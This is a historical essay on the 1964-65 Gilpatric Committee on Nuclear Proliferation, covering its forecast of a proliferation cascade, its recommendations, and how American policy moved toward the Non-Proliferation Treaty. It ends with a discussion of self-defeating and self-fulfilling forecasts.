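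Gilpatric was a Wall Street lawyer who had been McNamara's deputy until early that year. Two of the other nine members had worked on nuclear weapons. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist, had helped design the first atomic bombs and later became Eisenhower's science adviser. Herbert York, a physicist, had been the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore. Allen Dulles had run the CIA when it produced its first estimates of proliferation. General Alfred Gruenther had commanded NATO's forces in Europe, and John McCloy had been the American high commissioner in Germany after the war. Arthur Dean had negotiated with the Soviet Union in Geneva over the test ban. William Webster ran a power company in New England and had helped build one of the country's first commercial nuclear plants. Arthur Watson headed IBM's foreign business, and James Perkins was president of Cornell University.

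The committee's members had extensive experience with weapons, Europe and the Soviet Union, but none was known as a specialist on India or Japan, the two countries on which their forecast would depend.

Keeny directed the staff. George Rathjens came from ACDA, and Raymond Garthoff represented the State Department. Rathjens wrote a paper on bombing China's nuclear sites, an option the committee considered but did not recommend. A summary of one meeting, filed as *Pages 149-153 from Roswell Gilpatric Personal Papers 9-34-c-4-4-3*, shows the members trying to reconcile conflicting policies. The MLF, Atoms for Peace and military aid each served some other purpose but might help a country toward a bomb. At the same meeting, they heard a briefing on the technical and economic changes that were bringing nuclear weapons within reach of several nations.

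The committee also had a paper from Walt Rostow, who had succeeded McGhee as the State Department's head of policy planning. Rostow's *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (1964), dated 19 November, is the most careful attempt in these files to work out what governments wanted. He complained that officials alternated between grand arms control schemes and a little pressure here and there. He argued that each government was weighing its own reasons, and that the United States had to find out what those reasons were and change them.

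Rostow listed six reasons for building a bomb:

- national pride;
- a seat at the top table of East-West diplomacy;
- influence over one's own superpower ally;
- a last resort if alliances failed;
- extra weight in other diplomacy and military moves;
- access to advanced industrial technology.

He weighed these against the cost, public feeling, the reactions of neighbors, and several security risks. A small arsenal would become a Soviet or American target and might not deter a superpower anyway. It might also give an ally an excuse not to defend the country.

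He then applied the list to four countries. India had the strongest security argument of any country he had examined so far, because it had no firm alliance, but Indian leaders also worried about the cost, about Pakistan, and about losing American and Soviet support. Japan had lived under the threat of Soviet weapons for years with American protection, so a Chinese bomb changed less there, and opposition to nuclear weapons was probably stronger than in India. Israel's motive was almost purely military. Its leaders feared an Arab attack so fast that Western help would arrive too late, and Rostow thought that little besides their relationship with Washington was holding them back. Sweden had a similar but weaker military motive. He left out West Germany, which he called "peculiarly complex".

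Rostow thought one country's bomb could affect another's decision. He blamed Britain for paying little attention to how its bomb would influence France and Germany, and he expected Sweden's choice to depend on whether efforts elsewhere succeeded. But he insisted that each case was in an important sense unique. He also doubted that a treaty or test ban would do much unless the United States dealt with the other motives first, whereas Foster had put both at the top of his list.

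### The argument of the report

The committee met Johnson on 21 January 1965, the day after his inauguration. That morning or shortly before, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had warned him in a memorandum that the committee "comes down hard on one side of this tough question" and that Rusk had "real doubts". The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting quotes the memorandum. In public, Johnson thanked the members for their counsel but did not disclose what they had advised.

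The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation admitted in its report that its members had disagreed at first, but they were now unanimous that preventing the further spread of nuclear weapons was "clearly in the national interest".

The committee began by claiming that any new nuclear arsenal would harm the United States, however primitive it was and even if it belonged to a friendly country. It would complicate the balance between the superpowers, make neighbors suspicious, waste poor countries' money and hinder arms control. Eventually it might threaten Americans directly. As more states acquired nuclear weapons, American influence would shrink, and voters would press for isolation to keep out of other countries' nuclear wars. The committee thought isolation would not help, since some of the new arsenals, perhaps in the Western Hemisphere, could each kill millions of Americans.

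A paper on a nuclear-armed China posted by the National Security Archive, apparently the Pentagon's alarmed paper of 7 October, contains a similar prediction. Its author expected Asian governments to notice growing American caution and ask the United States to leave, until Washington had to rely "entirely upon our own real estate". The paper was about an enemy's bomb, but the committee had to apply much the same reasoning to bombs in general because Rusk was asking about friendly countries' bombs.

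The committee wrote that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". Civilian programs were putting the knowledge, equipment and materials for a bomb into many hands, and the Chinese test had strengthened the belief that a country with modest industry could make a bomb and that a country needed one to count as a world leader. The committee wrote that India and Japan "may both be approaching decisions" to start weapons programs. It made no distinction between the two, though Foster and Rostow had both treated Japan as the less urgent case.

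The committee then replied to Rusk, conceding that it might be tempting to accept an Indian or Japanese bomb as a counterweight to China's. But it did not believe that the spread "would or could be stopped there". It thought a decision by either country to build a bomb would probably set off a "chain reaction", or what political scientists now call a proliferation cascade, in states such as Pakistan, Israel and Egypt. After that, it would be unrealistic to hope that West Germany and other European countries would hold back.

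Some links in this chain are much stronger than others. Pakistan had an obvious reason to answer an Indian bomb, as McGhee had recognized in 1961. The reason a bomb in India or Japan would lead Israel to build one is less clear, since Israel's fears, according to Rostow, were about Egypt. Egypt had a motive to match Israel, but McNamara estimated that it was more than ten years from a first test. An Indian bomb did not threaten West Germany, so the German link makes sense only if the issue was status, as Foster had argued. The committee did not explain how any of these links would work, and it presented several rivalries and a question of prestige as a single process.

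The committee's wording also gets firmer as its argument goes on. It says that India and Japan "may" be near a decision and that a decision would "probably" lead to others, but by the end it is "convinced" that without energetic steps an accelerating increase "will occur". Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 60 percent chance of an Indian or Japanese decision, a 70 percent chance that it would set off the states named next, and a 70 percent chance that Germany would then follow. The whole sequence would have about a 30 percent chance, which is high enough to worry about but too low to justify "will".

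The committee said the acceleration might begin "within a matter of months". It was counting nations "engaged in nuclear weapons programs", which could begin years before a country had a bomb, so it was not predicting new bombs within months. It gave no total and no end date. The six countries it named and the five that already had the bomb make eleven, well short of Kennedy's fifteen to twenty-five, though the committee left the number of "other European countries" open.

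Like Kennedy's forecast, the committee's was conditional, but its condition was much easier to find. The increase would come unless governments took "energetic and comprehensive steps" in the near future. Under a heading about a major effort's "promise of success", the committee admitted that even major efforts might fail to stop or greatly slow the spread. It still recommended them, reasoning that long-term success would bring enormous rewards and even partial success would justify the effort.

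### What the committee recommended

The committee wanted the widest possible treaty against both giving away and acquiring nuclear weapons. It was ready to put strong pressure on West Germany, France, India, Japan, Israel, Egypt and Sweden to take part. It thought action against single countries was unlikely to succeed without a general prohibition, a view closer to Foster's than to Rostow's.

The committee also recommended a comprehensive test ban, including underground tests. It said the United States should go ahead without France or China if necessary, and ask for as few inspections on Soviet soil as it could safely accept. The committee would allow an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions only if someone could devise a procedure that kept countries from using them as a cover for developing weapons. This was a sensible worry, since India called its first nuclear test, nine years later,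 a peaceful nuclear explosion. The committee also supported nuclear-free zones in Latin America and Africa, and hoped that the African zone might include Israel and Egypt.

For individual countries, the committee followed something like Rostow's method, fitting offers and threats to each government's motives. Its list of measures for India was the longest. If the Indian government asked, the United States should offer credible assurance that it would act after a nuclear attack on India, in exchange for a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It should help with scientific projects, in fields such as health, natural resources and birth control, that would bring India prestige without bringing it closer to a bomb. It should also back a larger Indian role in the United Nations for as long as India stayed non-nuclear. If India went ahead with nuclear weapons anyway, the United States should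 reconsider its economic and military aid, and might tell Indian officials this beforehand.

This was also the committee's answer to Rusk's complaint about who would have to deter China. The United States would take on more of that responsibility, though the members hoped to avoid a formal guarantee.

The committee recommended that the United States reaffirm its commitment to defend Japan and support a larger role for it in the world, without attaching a specific threat. It recommended that Israel keep its American assurances against being overrun by Egypt, but lose them if it developed a nuclear weapon. The committee wanted Egypt to understand that the United States probably could not restrain Israel if Egypt acquired the bomb. It also asked the State, Treasury and Commerce departments to prepare economic restrictions that the president could quickly impose on any non-nuclear country, strong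 enough to make it reverse a decision to build or buy nuclear weapons.

The members could not agree about Germany. By then Britain had proposed a variant of the MLF, the Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF), which was to absorb Britain's nuclear forces. Several members thought a force of this kind might be essential to keep the Germans from eventually wanting their own bomb. Others thought more consultation and planning within NATO would be enough, and that the United States could tell West Germany that American troops would not stay in a nuclear-armed Germany. A third group wanted to stress German reunification, which they considered incompatible with a German bomb.

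They did agree that work on the treaty should not wait for a decision on the joint force, and that officials should urgently look for alternatives to the force. This gave the treaty priority in practice, but the committee did not tell Johnson to drop the force. It advised him to review the priority of the two aims carefully if they seriously conflicted. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between Secretary of State Rusk* (1965), the committee also left open whether a treaty should permit arrangements like the MLF.

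On civilian nuclear power, the committee recommended insisting on safeguards for every program, strengthening the IAEA, persuading other suppliers to demand the same conditions, and ending special subsidies for reactors abroad. It conceded that all industrial countries would probably have fissile material in the long run, whatever anyone did. Safeguards could therefore delay proliferation and make cheating riskier, but they could not keep fissile material scarce forever.

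The last group of proposals concerned the countries that already had nuclear weapons. The committee thought other countries were unlikely to forgo them indefinitely while the superpowers continued their arms race. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop producing fissile material for weapons, freeze their missiles and bombers and then cut them by perhaps 30 percent, and stop building new launchers for 18 to 24 months. It also recommended that NATO rely less on tactical nuclear weapons and that every American nuclear weapon overseas have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps anyone without the code from arming it. *Briefing to the Gilpatric Committee by William J. Howard* (1964) covered these locks, among other subjects. The committee also asked for a high-level review of policy toward China, because it thought neither proliferation nor peace could be managed for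 long without it.

### What the intelligence agencies expected

On 21 October 1964, five days after the Chinese test, the agencies finished a new estimate of proliferation over the next decade. As in 1963, they judged that proliferation would not be widespread. India was the only additional country they thought likely to develop nuclear weapons, according to the summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Prospects for a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Over the Next Decade* (1964). The table compares the committee's views on five countries with the agencies' views, as described in Burr's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* (2012).

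| Country | Agencies, October 1964 | Committee, January 1965 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Better than even chance of deciding to build within a few years | May be near a decision | First explosion in 1974 |
| Japan | Odds against | May be near a decision | No bomb |
| Israel | Probably undecided | Would probably follow India or Japan | First bomb in 1967 |
| West Germany | Unlikely | Unrealistic to expect restraint after a chain reaction | No bomb |
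| Sweden | Less than even chance | Not named in the forecast | No bomb |

The agencies were right about three of the five. Their worst mistake was Israel, where the prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, had made the basic decisions in 1962. They had been closer in 1963, when they expected an Israeli attempt. In 1964 they gave weight to Israel's lack of any known plant for extracting plutonium, and estimated that it would need two years to build one and two more to prepare a bomb for an aircraft. The committee did no better on Israel, which it treated as a country that might react to another country's decision.

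The agencies may have been too alarmed even about India. Jonas Schneider, in his chapter of Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty's *The Politics and Science of Prevision*, argues that they knew a lot about India's reactors but very little about its leaders' thinking. They forecast that "internal pressures" for a bomb would probably rise, without evidence that the government wanted one. India did not decide to produce nuclear weapons until years later.

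The agencies also disagreed with the committee about the harm proliferation would do. They did not expect new arsenals in smaller countries to upset the world balance of power, and they thought the French and Chinese bombs would matter far more. But they saw a danger that a regional war could draw the superpowers into a nuclear confrontation, and they thought an accidental explosion anywhere would have far-reaching consequences.

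### Why the darker forecast prevailed

Schneider calls the committee's premise "strongly at odds" with what the intelligence community believed, and points out that the alarming forecasts of the mid-1960s came from panels and agencies outside that community. The committee's members probably knew what the intelligence community believed. They had consulted the relevant departments, Dulles had spent years approving estimates of this kind, and the CIA director at the time, John McCone, was in the room when they presented their report. But they did not mention the October estimate in the report or explain why they departed from it. They did acknowledge disagreement within the government over whether prevention was feasible and what it would cost.

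The committee's forecast was closer to the agencies' on India than on what would follow. If the committee accepted the agencies' judgment that India would more likely than not decide to build nuclear weapons, it already had the first step of its cascade. It added the claim that other countries would follow. Foster's paper contained most of that argument, including regional rivals copying one another, Germany's resentment, and the warning that it was now or never. ACDA existed to negotiate agreements like the ones Foster wanted, and one of its officials was on the committee's staff. This doesn't prove that the members took the argument from Foster, but theirs closely resembles his.

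The committee also needed the prospect of a cascade to answer Rusk. His case for tolerating an Indian bomb would have been hard to dismiss if no other country would have followed India. Krepon thinks the panel could break new ground because its members' views did not differ too widely. Their three-way split over Germany suggests that their views did differ widely, and a shared fear of a cascade may have allowed them to sign the same report.

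The committee's members had little reason to argue over the odds of a cascade. They believed the benefits of even partial success would outweigh the drawbacks, and by that reasoning the United States needed much the same treaty, safeguards and assurances to India whether the chance was one in five or three in five.

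## Did the report change American policy?

Two days after the committee met Johnson, McGeorge Bundy sent its report to Rusk, McNamara, Foster and four other senior officials. Johnson wanted no one outside the Committee of Principals, his cabinet-level advisory group on arms control, to see it without his approval in each case. Bundy wrote that he could not "overstate the strength of the President's conviction" on this. His covering memorandum survives in the source notes to *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a U.S. Department of State collection of official papers. He also enclosed a 13-page draft of a National Security Action Memorandum (NSAM), a formal presidential order to the departments. Johnson never issued the order, which the committee believed would have put its recommendations into effect.

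In his memorandum on the day of the meeting, Bundy had cited Rusk's doubts as the reason for not discussing the report publicly for the moment. According to the State Department, he expected Johnson to take no position until his officials had studied the matter. The report was also awkward because it included possible threats against India, Israel and West Germany.

Journalists soon knew that the report existed but had a poor idea of its contents. According to Time's 1965 essay *Nuclear Proliferation*, the conclusions reportedly stayed secret because the committee had warned that close cooperation with Moscow would seriously weaken the Western alliance. In fact, the committee had urged early approaches to Moscow and thought the recent change of Soviet leaders might offer an immediate opening. Time's version sounds more like the argument of the report's opponents, so one of them may have been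 the magazine's source.

On 23 June 1965 Senator Robert Kennedy, the late president's brother, used his first major Senate speech to call for urgent action against the spread of nuclear weapons. His remedies, among them a treaty and a wider test ban, overlapped with the committee's. But Johnson had publicly proposed both measures in January 1964, according to the official history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), so the overlap doesn't show that Kennedy had seen the report. Five days after the speech, in NSAM 335, Johnson ordered ACDA to prepare a new arms control program, including measures against proliferation. He may have wanted to avoid being outflanked by a Kennedy, but the only evidence for that here is the timing.

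### What Washington had already proposed

Johnson had made his 1964 proposals in a message to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, where the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated alongside their allies and eight nonaligned countries. He proposed a non-proliferation agreement, a comprehensive test ban, a freeze on missiles and bombers, an end to producing fissile material for weapons, and observation posts to guard against surprise attack. A year later the Gilpatric Committee recommended all of these except the observation posts.

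The idea of a treaty was older still. The Western powers included a non-proliferation proposal in a disarmament package in 1957, and Ireland then took up the cause at the United Nations. The United States reluctantly supported an Irish resolution in 1959, voted against another in 1960, and joined a unanimous vote for a third in 1961. The 1961 resolution called for an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would not give up control of them or pass on the information needed to make them, and other states would not make them or acquire control of them.

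In March 1962 Rusk offered the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, a joint declaration along the same lines. Gromyko objected that Rusk's wording would allow nuclear weapons to reach German forces under NATO command. The two governments therefore had the outline of a treaty nearly three years before the committee reported, and were already arguing over the issue that would hold it up until the end of 1966.

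ACDA had also anticipated much of the committee's advice. In May 1964 Foster proposed that Washington stop insisting on China's signature, since China would almost certainly refuse and the demand would make any treaty impossible. In August he circulated a paper warning that there might soon be ten nuclear powers, and later twenty. He wanted to push harder for a treaty, use pressure and inducements suited to each country, and offer security guarantees where fear might drive a government to build a bomb. He gave India high priority.

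Foster's colleagues were not persuaded. Rusk wondered whether the Senate would approve non-proliferation measures without China. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was a bad time to expand the effort, mainly because negotiations over the MLF were entering a critical stage. Johnson had decided in April to keep working for the MLF and try to finish the negotiations by the end of the year.

Even so, the government had rejected the main alternative before the committee reported. In October 1964 Llewellyn Thompson's interagency group considered helping India develop nuclear weapons and ruled it out. At the November meeting, Rusk asked whether India and Japan might be better off with the bomb, but by the end he agreed that the policy against proliferation should continue.

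The committee therefore had few new ideas, but it had more authority than ACDA. ACDA was a young agency, and its rivals could accuse it of caring more about disarmament than about NATO. They could hardly say that of a committee that included a former commander of NATO's forces.

### From the report to a draft treaty

The first change came three months later, on 15 April 1965, when Foster warned the other Principals that the joint fleet might never exist but would "linger long enough in the wings" to prevent a treaty, so the United States might end up with neither. He suggested telling the Soviet Union privately that Washington would not press its allies to accept the fleet, and then looking for treaty language that neither approved nor banned it.

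On 22 April the Principals agreed to tell Moscow that they had such a treaty in mind. They also agreed to keep supporting the fleet. These decisions were fairly close to what the committee had advised, and every official present was entitled to read its report. But in ACDA's history the decision follows from Foster's memorandum, and the committee plays no part in it.

The new position did not last. By July, nearly six months after the report, the British government had drafted its own treaty, which would have banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to any "association of States". The State Department prepared a telegram telling the American mission to NATO that a treaty should not rule out the joint fleet. ACDA wanted to add that American policy was under review and might change. State Department officials cut the addition without consulting ACDA and listed an ACDA official, Lawrence Weiler,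 as the telegram's co-drafter without his knowledge. Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, protested to Rusk.

Four days after Fisher's protest, the American ambassador in London, David Bruce, reported that the two governments were on a "collision course". The British public strongly favored a treaty, and the British government might present its draft in Geneva whatever its allies thought. According to ACDA's history, Washington reevaluated its policy immediately. The next day the State Department sent Bruce new treaty language, which Fisher had drafted.

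The United States presented its own draft in Geneva on 17 August 1965. Under it, nuclear states would promise not to transfer weapons into the "national control" of any non-nuclear country, or do anything else that increased the number of states or organizations with independent power to use them. This left a gap for what officials called the European option. If Britain, for example, merged its arsenal into a European force, that force could decide by majority vote to fire its weapons, and the number of independent nuclear forces would not rise. Lord Chalfont, the British disarmament minister, said publicly that he would rather close the gap. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, accused the United States of "legalizing" the MLF.

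ACDA had predicted this reaction. In its reply to NSAM 335, which Fisher circulated on 31 July, it advised that Moscow would never accept a treaty that clearly left room for the fleet, and it recommended vaguer wording. The United States ignored the advice less than three weeks later. Johnson's order had produced a program with the treaty as its top item, but it had not yet changed the American position on the fleet, which mattered most to Moscow.

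Few people in Washington expected a quick agreement. Hughes (1965), who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote in mid-July in *Attitudes of Selected Countries on Accession to a Soviet Co-sponsored Draft Agreement* that joint American and Soviet sponsorship of a treaty was "highly questionable and unlikely" at that stage. His analysts' forecasts for individual countries were more accurate. They expected West Germany to resist behind the scenes but probably sign if enough others did, and Sweden to stall and then sign, perhaps with a reservation. Both countries eventually joined.

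### The slow end of the joint fleet

The MLF was already in trouble when the committee reported. In December 1964 Johnson had told his negotiators to stop pressing the allies to accept it, and the deadline he had set that spring passed without an agreement. But officials in Washington did not want to tell the West Germans that it was finished. Their foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, said in July 1965 that Germany would promise its allies to renounce nuclear weapons of its own if they set up a multilateral force or "something similar".

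The Soviet government opposed the plan in every form. Gromyko told Rusk in December 1964 that Moscow would regard the fleet as a "hostile act". Rusk offered to include arrangements to stop the Germans from acquiring the weapons. Gromyko replied that the Soviet Union could not rely on assurances, locks or technical devices for its security, because policy could override them.

Congress made the plan harder to defend. In January 1966 Senator John Pastore and 55 colleagues introduced a resolution supporting the government's efforts against proliferation. The Senate passed it unanimously in May. At the hearings, Rusk and McNamara both said that the United States would keep its veto over the use of nuclear weapons in any NATO arrangement. After that, the United States had little reason to hold up a treaty for the sake of a force without an American veto. In July Fisher used their testimony to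 argue for dropping the words "national control".

The military case for further nuclear sharing had also disappeared by June 1966, when the Joint Chiefs concluded that NATO had no current military need for it. When the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, visited Johnson in September, he asked for a say in how the alliance would use nuclear weapons but did not press for a share in the weapons themselves. McNamara was already offering such a say through a NATO committee on nuclear planning, which had become the Nuclear Planning Group by December. Some members of the Gilpatric Committee had preferred this kind of arrangement.

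That month Willy Brandt, who had just replaced Schröder as foreign minister, told Rusk to forget the European option. He reasoned that a united Europe would either inherit the status of its nuclear members or have to renegotiate the treaty. He had no objection to the wording Rusk showed him, but wasn't sure he could get the cabinet to accept it.

### "To any recipient whatsoever"

As the plan for the MLF lost support, the negotiators still had to agree on what a nuclear state would promise not to hand over, and to whom. The Soviet Union had answered the American draft treaty with its own in September 1965. The Soviet draft would have banned giving non-nuclear states any part in the "ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons, even through soldiers under an alliance's command. Read strictly, it would have banned both the MLF and the existing arrangements under which American bombs were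 stationed with West German and other allied forces, in American custody, for use in a war.

In March 1966 the United States tried to solve the problem by defining "control" as the right or ability to fire a nuclear weapon without the "concurrent decision" of an existing nuclear state. Tsarapkin had already rejected this definition in private. He complained that it would let allies own the weapons and have them at their disposal, lacking only the right to fire them.

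In June a Soviet diplomat, J. M. Vorontsov, said privately that Moscow did not intend to upset NATO's existing arrangements. It was concerned about West German "physical access" to the weapons. Rusk thought the Soviets might be starting to change their position, and wrote a short treaty banning physical access. Fisher then pointed out that allied troops already transported American nuclear weapons and attached them to their own planes and missiles. Electronic locks prevented unauthorized use, but it would be hard to claim that the troops had no physical access. Rusk's treaty would therefore have given Moscow a strong reason to demand an end to the arrangements that Vorontsov had said it did not intend to upset.

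Not everyone in the American delegation knew this. On 28 June Foster told the Geneva conference that the allies could not store, transport or attach American nuclear weapons. An officer on the Joint Staff in Washington had written the statement for him, and ACDA's historian noted that the statement was "not accurate".

At the end of July, Fisher gave the new Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, a simpler, one-sentence draft, which he presented as his own idea. It banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to any non-nuclear state and dropped the definition of control. Roshchin thought it was a step forward, but it did not mention transfers through alliances. In late September, Rusk and Gromyko took over the discussion in New York, while Foster and Roshchin worked on the wording. On 28 September, the two negotiators provisionally agreed to ban transfers to non-nuclear states "either individually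 or collectively" with other members of an alliance.

Officials in Washington refused to accept it. Rusk recorded that Johnson would not turn American weapons over to any other nation and did not expect that to change. But Johnson would not sign a treaty that committed the United States "to act as if there were no alliance". The two governments now agreed on nearly everything they intended to do. The remaining problem was that naming alliances in the treaty would humiliate the Germans, while not mentioning alliances made Gromyko suspicious.

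The two sides settled the dispute with wording that named no specific recipients. In September the American negotiators had suggested that the treaty could ban transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", based on an idea from Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser. Gromyko rejected the phrase in October because he thought it might still permit collective control. The Soviet delegation proposed the same phrase in November, and on 5 December Roshchin told Foster that his side was ready to accept a version that also banned any transfer of control. Foster recommended this version to Rusk, who showed it to the main allies a week later.

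The wording covered an alliance fleet without mentioning NATO or Germany. It allowed the bombs in Europe to stay because the United States kept control of them, and it did not restrict consultation among allies. It also banned transferring finished weapons to Britain, which American law already prohibited, but left the United States free to help Britain make its own. The negotiators kept this text for the first article of the NPT, changing only "explosives" to "explosive devices".

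Broader relations between the two governments had improved by then. The historian of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) noticed a marked decline in polemics between them at the United Nations that autumn. A resolution they jointly sponsored there passed by 110 votes to 1, with Albania against. The Vietnam War did less damage to the talks than one might expect. ACDA suggested in a summary volume of its history that this was because the war did not involve nuclear weapons, which the two powers mainly wanted to negotiate about.

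### Inspections, India and the signing

The next obstacle was safeguards. The United States had wanted mandatory inspections of civilian programs in non-nuclear states, but its allies thought the other non-nuclear countries would reject them as discriminatory. The August 1965 draft therefore called only for cooperation, which "dismayed" Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. As late as 25 November 1966, Roshchin said he would be happy to leave safeguards out, but a week later his delegation decided that they were desirable.

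The Soviet side then insisted on inspectors from the IAEA. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, already inspected West Germany, Italy and four other countries, but Moscow regarded this as members of a military bloc inspecting each other. In August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts with the safeguards article left blank. The text they added in January 1968 let states make agreements with the IAEA either singly or as a group. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

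India did not sign, and it never got the firm assurance the Gilpatric Committee had recommended. In April 1965 Thompson's group gave the Principals two draft declarations. One repeated the general promise of support Johnson had made after China's test, and the other promised "a prompt response" to Chinese nuclear aggression against any free country in Asia. The Principals did not choose between them.

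Foster suggested putting a promise of assistance into the treaty itself, along with a pledge not to use nuclear weapons against its non-nuclear members unless another nuclear state was involved in the aggression. The Joint Chiefs opposed any limit on use because it would reduce American flexibility. In February 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, made a similar offer that covered only countries without nuclear weapons on their soil. American officials objected that this left out allies such as West Germany and would do little for India, since China was not going to sign.

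They had nothing stronger to offer in its place. Rusk was reluctant to take on new commitments when senators already thought the country had too many, and McNamara saw no point in even considering them. In the end, the committee's most important proposal for India received one of the weakest responses, a UN Security Council resolution in June 1968 with general promises of help from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

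### What happened to the recommendations

The table compares the main recommendations of the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation with the outcomes. "Not achieved" means the United States pursued a measure but could not get an agreement.

| Recommendation | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty against giving away or acquiring nuclear weapons | The NPT opened for signature in July 1968 | Adopted late |
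| Not letting the treaty wait for a joint NATO force | Washington protected the force in its drafts until the second half of 1966 | Adopted late |
| An alternative to the force for West Germany | NATO set up its Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966 | Adopted |
| Safeguards on all civilian programs | Not mandatory in the 1965 draft; the NPT required them of non-nuclear states | Adopted late |
| Nuclear-free zone in Latin America | Latin American states signed a treaty in 1967, and the United States signed a supporting protocol in 1968 | Adopted |
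| No loophole for "peaceful" explosions | The NPT barred non-nuclear members from having any nuclear explosive device | Adopted |
| Credible assurance to India | General Security Council resolution in June 1968 | Adopted late and in a weak form |
| Economic restrictions ready to impose on would-be nuclear states | State Department officials opposed even a vague threat in August 1965 | Dropped |
| Comprehensive test ban | The United States offered to reconsider inspections in 1965, without result | Not achieved |
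| End to production of fissile material for weapons | The Soviet Union was not interested | Not achieved |
| Freeze on missiles and bombers, with a 30 percent cut | First limits on missiles in 1972, with no such cut | Adopted late and in part |

The government did fairly well on measures that asked non-nuclear countries to accept restrictions, but badly on those that required the superpowers to restrain themselves or the United States to threaten its friends. The eight nonaligned countries at Geneva had complained about this imbalance throughout and wanted the treaty tied to steps toward nuclear disarmament. They got a promise of negotiations and a conference after five years to review the treaty.

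### How much of this was the committee's doing?

Michael Krepon gives the committee the most credit. At Arms Control Wonk, he calls its proposals "far-sighted and even radical" and writes that they led to the NPT and to arms talks with Moscow. The proposals match what happened later quite well, but they also match Johnson's public message of January 1964 and Foster's papers of that year, so the resemblance alone can't show that the committee caused anything.

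Historians have made more careful claims. Francis Gavin, in *Blasts from the Past* in the journal *International Security*, writes that the report would "help to transform" American policy and pave the way for the NPT. He places the report in a wider shift, in which Washington came to apply the same rule to allies and adversaries. Jonas Schneider and Brands, in *Rethinking nonproliferation* (2006), also give the committee a large role.

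The shift Gavin describes did happen, at least on paper. In 1964 American officials were planning a nuclear fleet with West Germany and asking whether India should have the bomb. By 1968 they had signed a treaty meant to keep any more countries from getting one. But the shift began before the committee's work, since Thompson's group had already rejected an Indian bomb. The rule also had exceptions, including the help to Britain and the bombs in West Germany. One complaint in a review of later scholarship, published by the online international security forum ISSF, is that historians sometimes overstate the consistency of American non-proliferation policy.

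Nicholas Miller (2015) instead attributes the change to China's test, which he argues made officials more afraid of a nuclear domino effect and convinced them that they could not limit the spread to friendly countries. On this account, the fear mattered more than any one report. His account fits the documents well, except that ACDA was already using the argument in May 1964, five months before the test.

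The evidence that the report influenced policy weakens with each later step. Bundy's memorandum proves that the Principals received it. In these records, only a shared subject and an interval of five months connect the report to NSAM 335, and Robert Kennedy's speech was much closer in time. ACDA answered Johnson's order with a program, but according to the agency's own history, British pressure made Washington rethink its position that July. The negotiations of 1966 are documented almost day by day, and officials said they changed position because of Soviet hints, testimony to Congress, and the declining prospects of the joint fleet.

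The Gilpatric group appears only once in ACDA's account of the years through 1966. That mention concerns December 1964, when the Joint Chiefs objected to an intensified effort against proliferation because it would preempt the group's conclusions. For a few weeks, the committee gave opponents of that effort a reason to wait.

This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because ACDA's historians searched only their own agency's files. Johnson had let very few people see the report, and ACDA, which claimed "the leading role" in the treaty, had little reason to share the credit. If the report influenced Johnson, the evidence would more likely be in White House papers or in his private conversations. Hearing ten respected men unanimously tell him that his secretary of state was wrong may have made him readier to back ACDA in 1966.

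Even without the committee, Foster would have kept writing the same memoranda, the British would have threatened to present their own treaty, and the fleet would still have been failing. The report may have made the change earlier or easier, but the treaty probably did not depend on it.

The warning probably influenced policy more than the committee did. Foster and Fisher argued in paper after paper that the spread of nuclear weapons would soon be impossible to stop, so a treaty could not wait for the proposed NATO nuclear fleet. But they also needed Moscow's agreement, and the forecast of ten or twenty nuclear powers does not seem to have persuaded Gromyko, who kept returning to West Germany in his talks with Rusk.

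## How can a self-defeating forecast be told from a wrong one?

A warning can change policy and still be wrong about the danger. To judge Kennedy's forecast, we need to know what other governments would have done if Washington had ignored it.

### Prophecies that change the outcome

The American sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumor that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton used "self-fulfilling prophecy" for an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He complained of a "reign of error", because whoever spread the rumor can cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right from the start.

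In a footnote, Merton named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behavior so much that the predicted event never happens, but he did not pursue the idea. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes a standard example that the philosopher Roger Buck gave later. An economist foresees a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and use their land for something else. The glut never comes, but the economist was right about what would have happened if the farmers had ignored the forecast.

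The possibility that a forecast was self-defeating can also let errors go unrecognized. An incompetent economist could predict a crop glut in an ordinary year and, when none occurred, claim that farmers had prevented it by heeding the forecast.

### Can a public forecast stay right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the behavior it was meant to predict, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023). The forecaster could adjust for the reaction, but people would then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on forever. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani describe this regress in *Reflexive Prediction*, a 1965 reply to Buck. They had found a way out of it in 1954, as had Herbert Simon, who was working separately on election forecasts.

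If R(f) is the outcome after a forecaster announces f, the forecast stays right when R(f) = f. In an invented example, a more alarming forecast makes governments work harder to prevent proliferation, so announcing f nuclear-armed states results in 15 − f/2 of them. If the forecaster announces 14, there will be 8. If the forecaster then corrects the number to 8, governments relax and there will be 11. Further corrections give 9.5, then 10.25, and approach 10, where the forecast matches the outcome.

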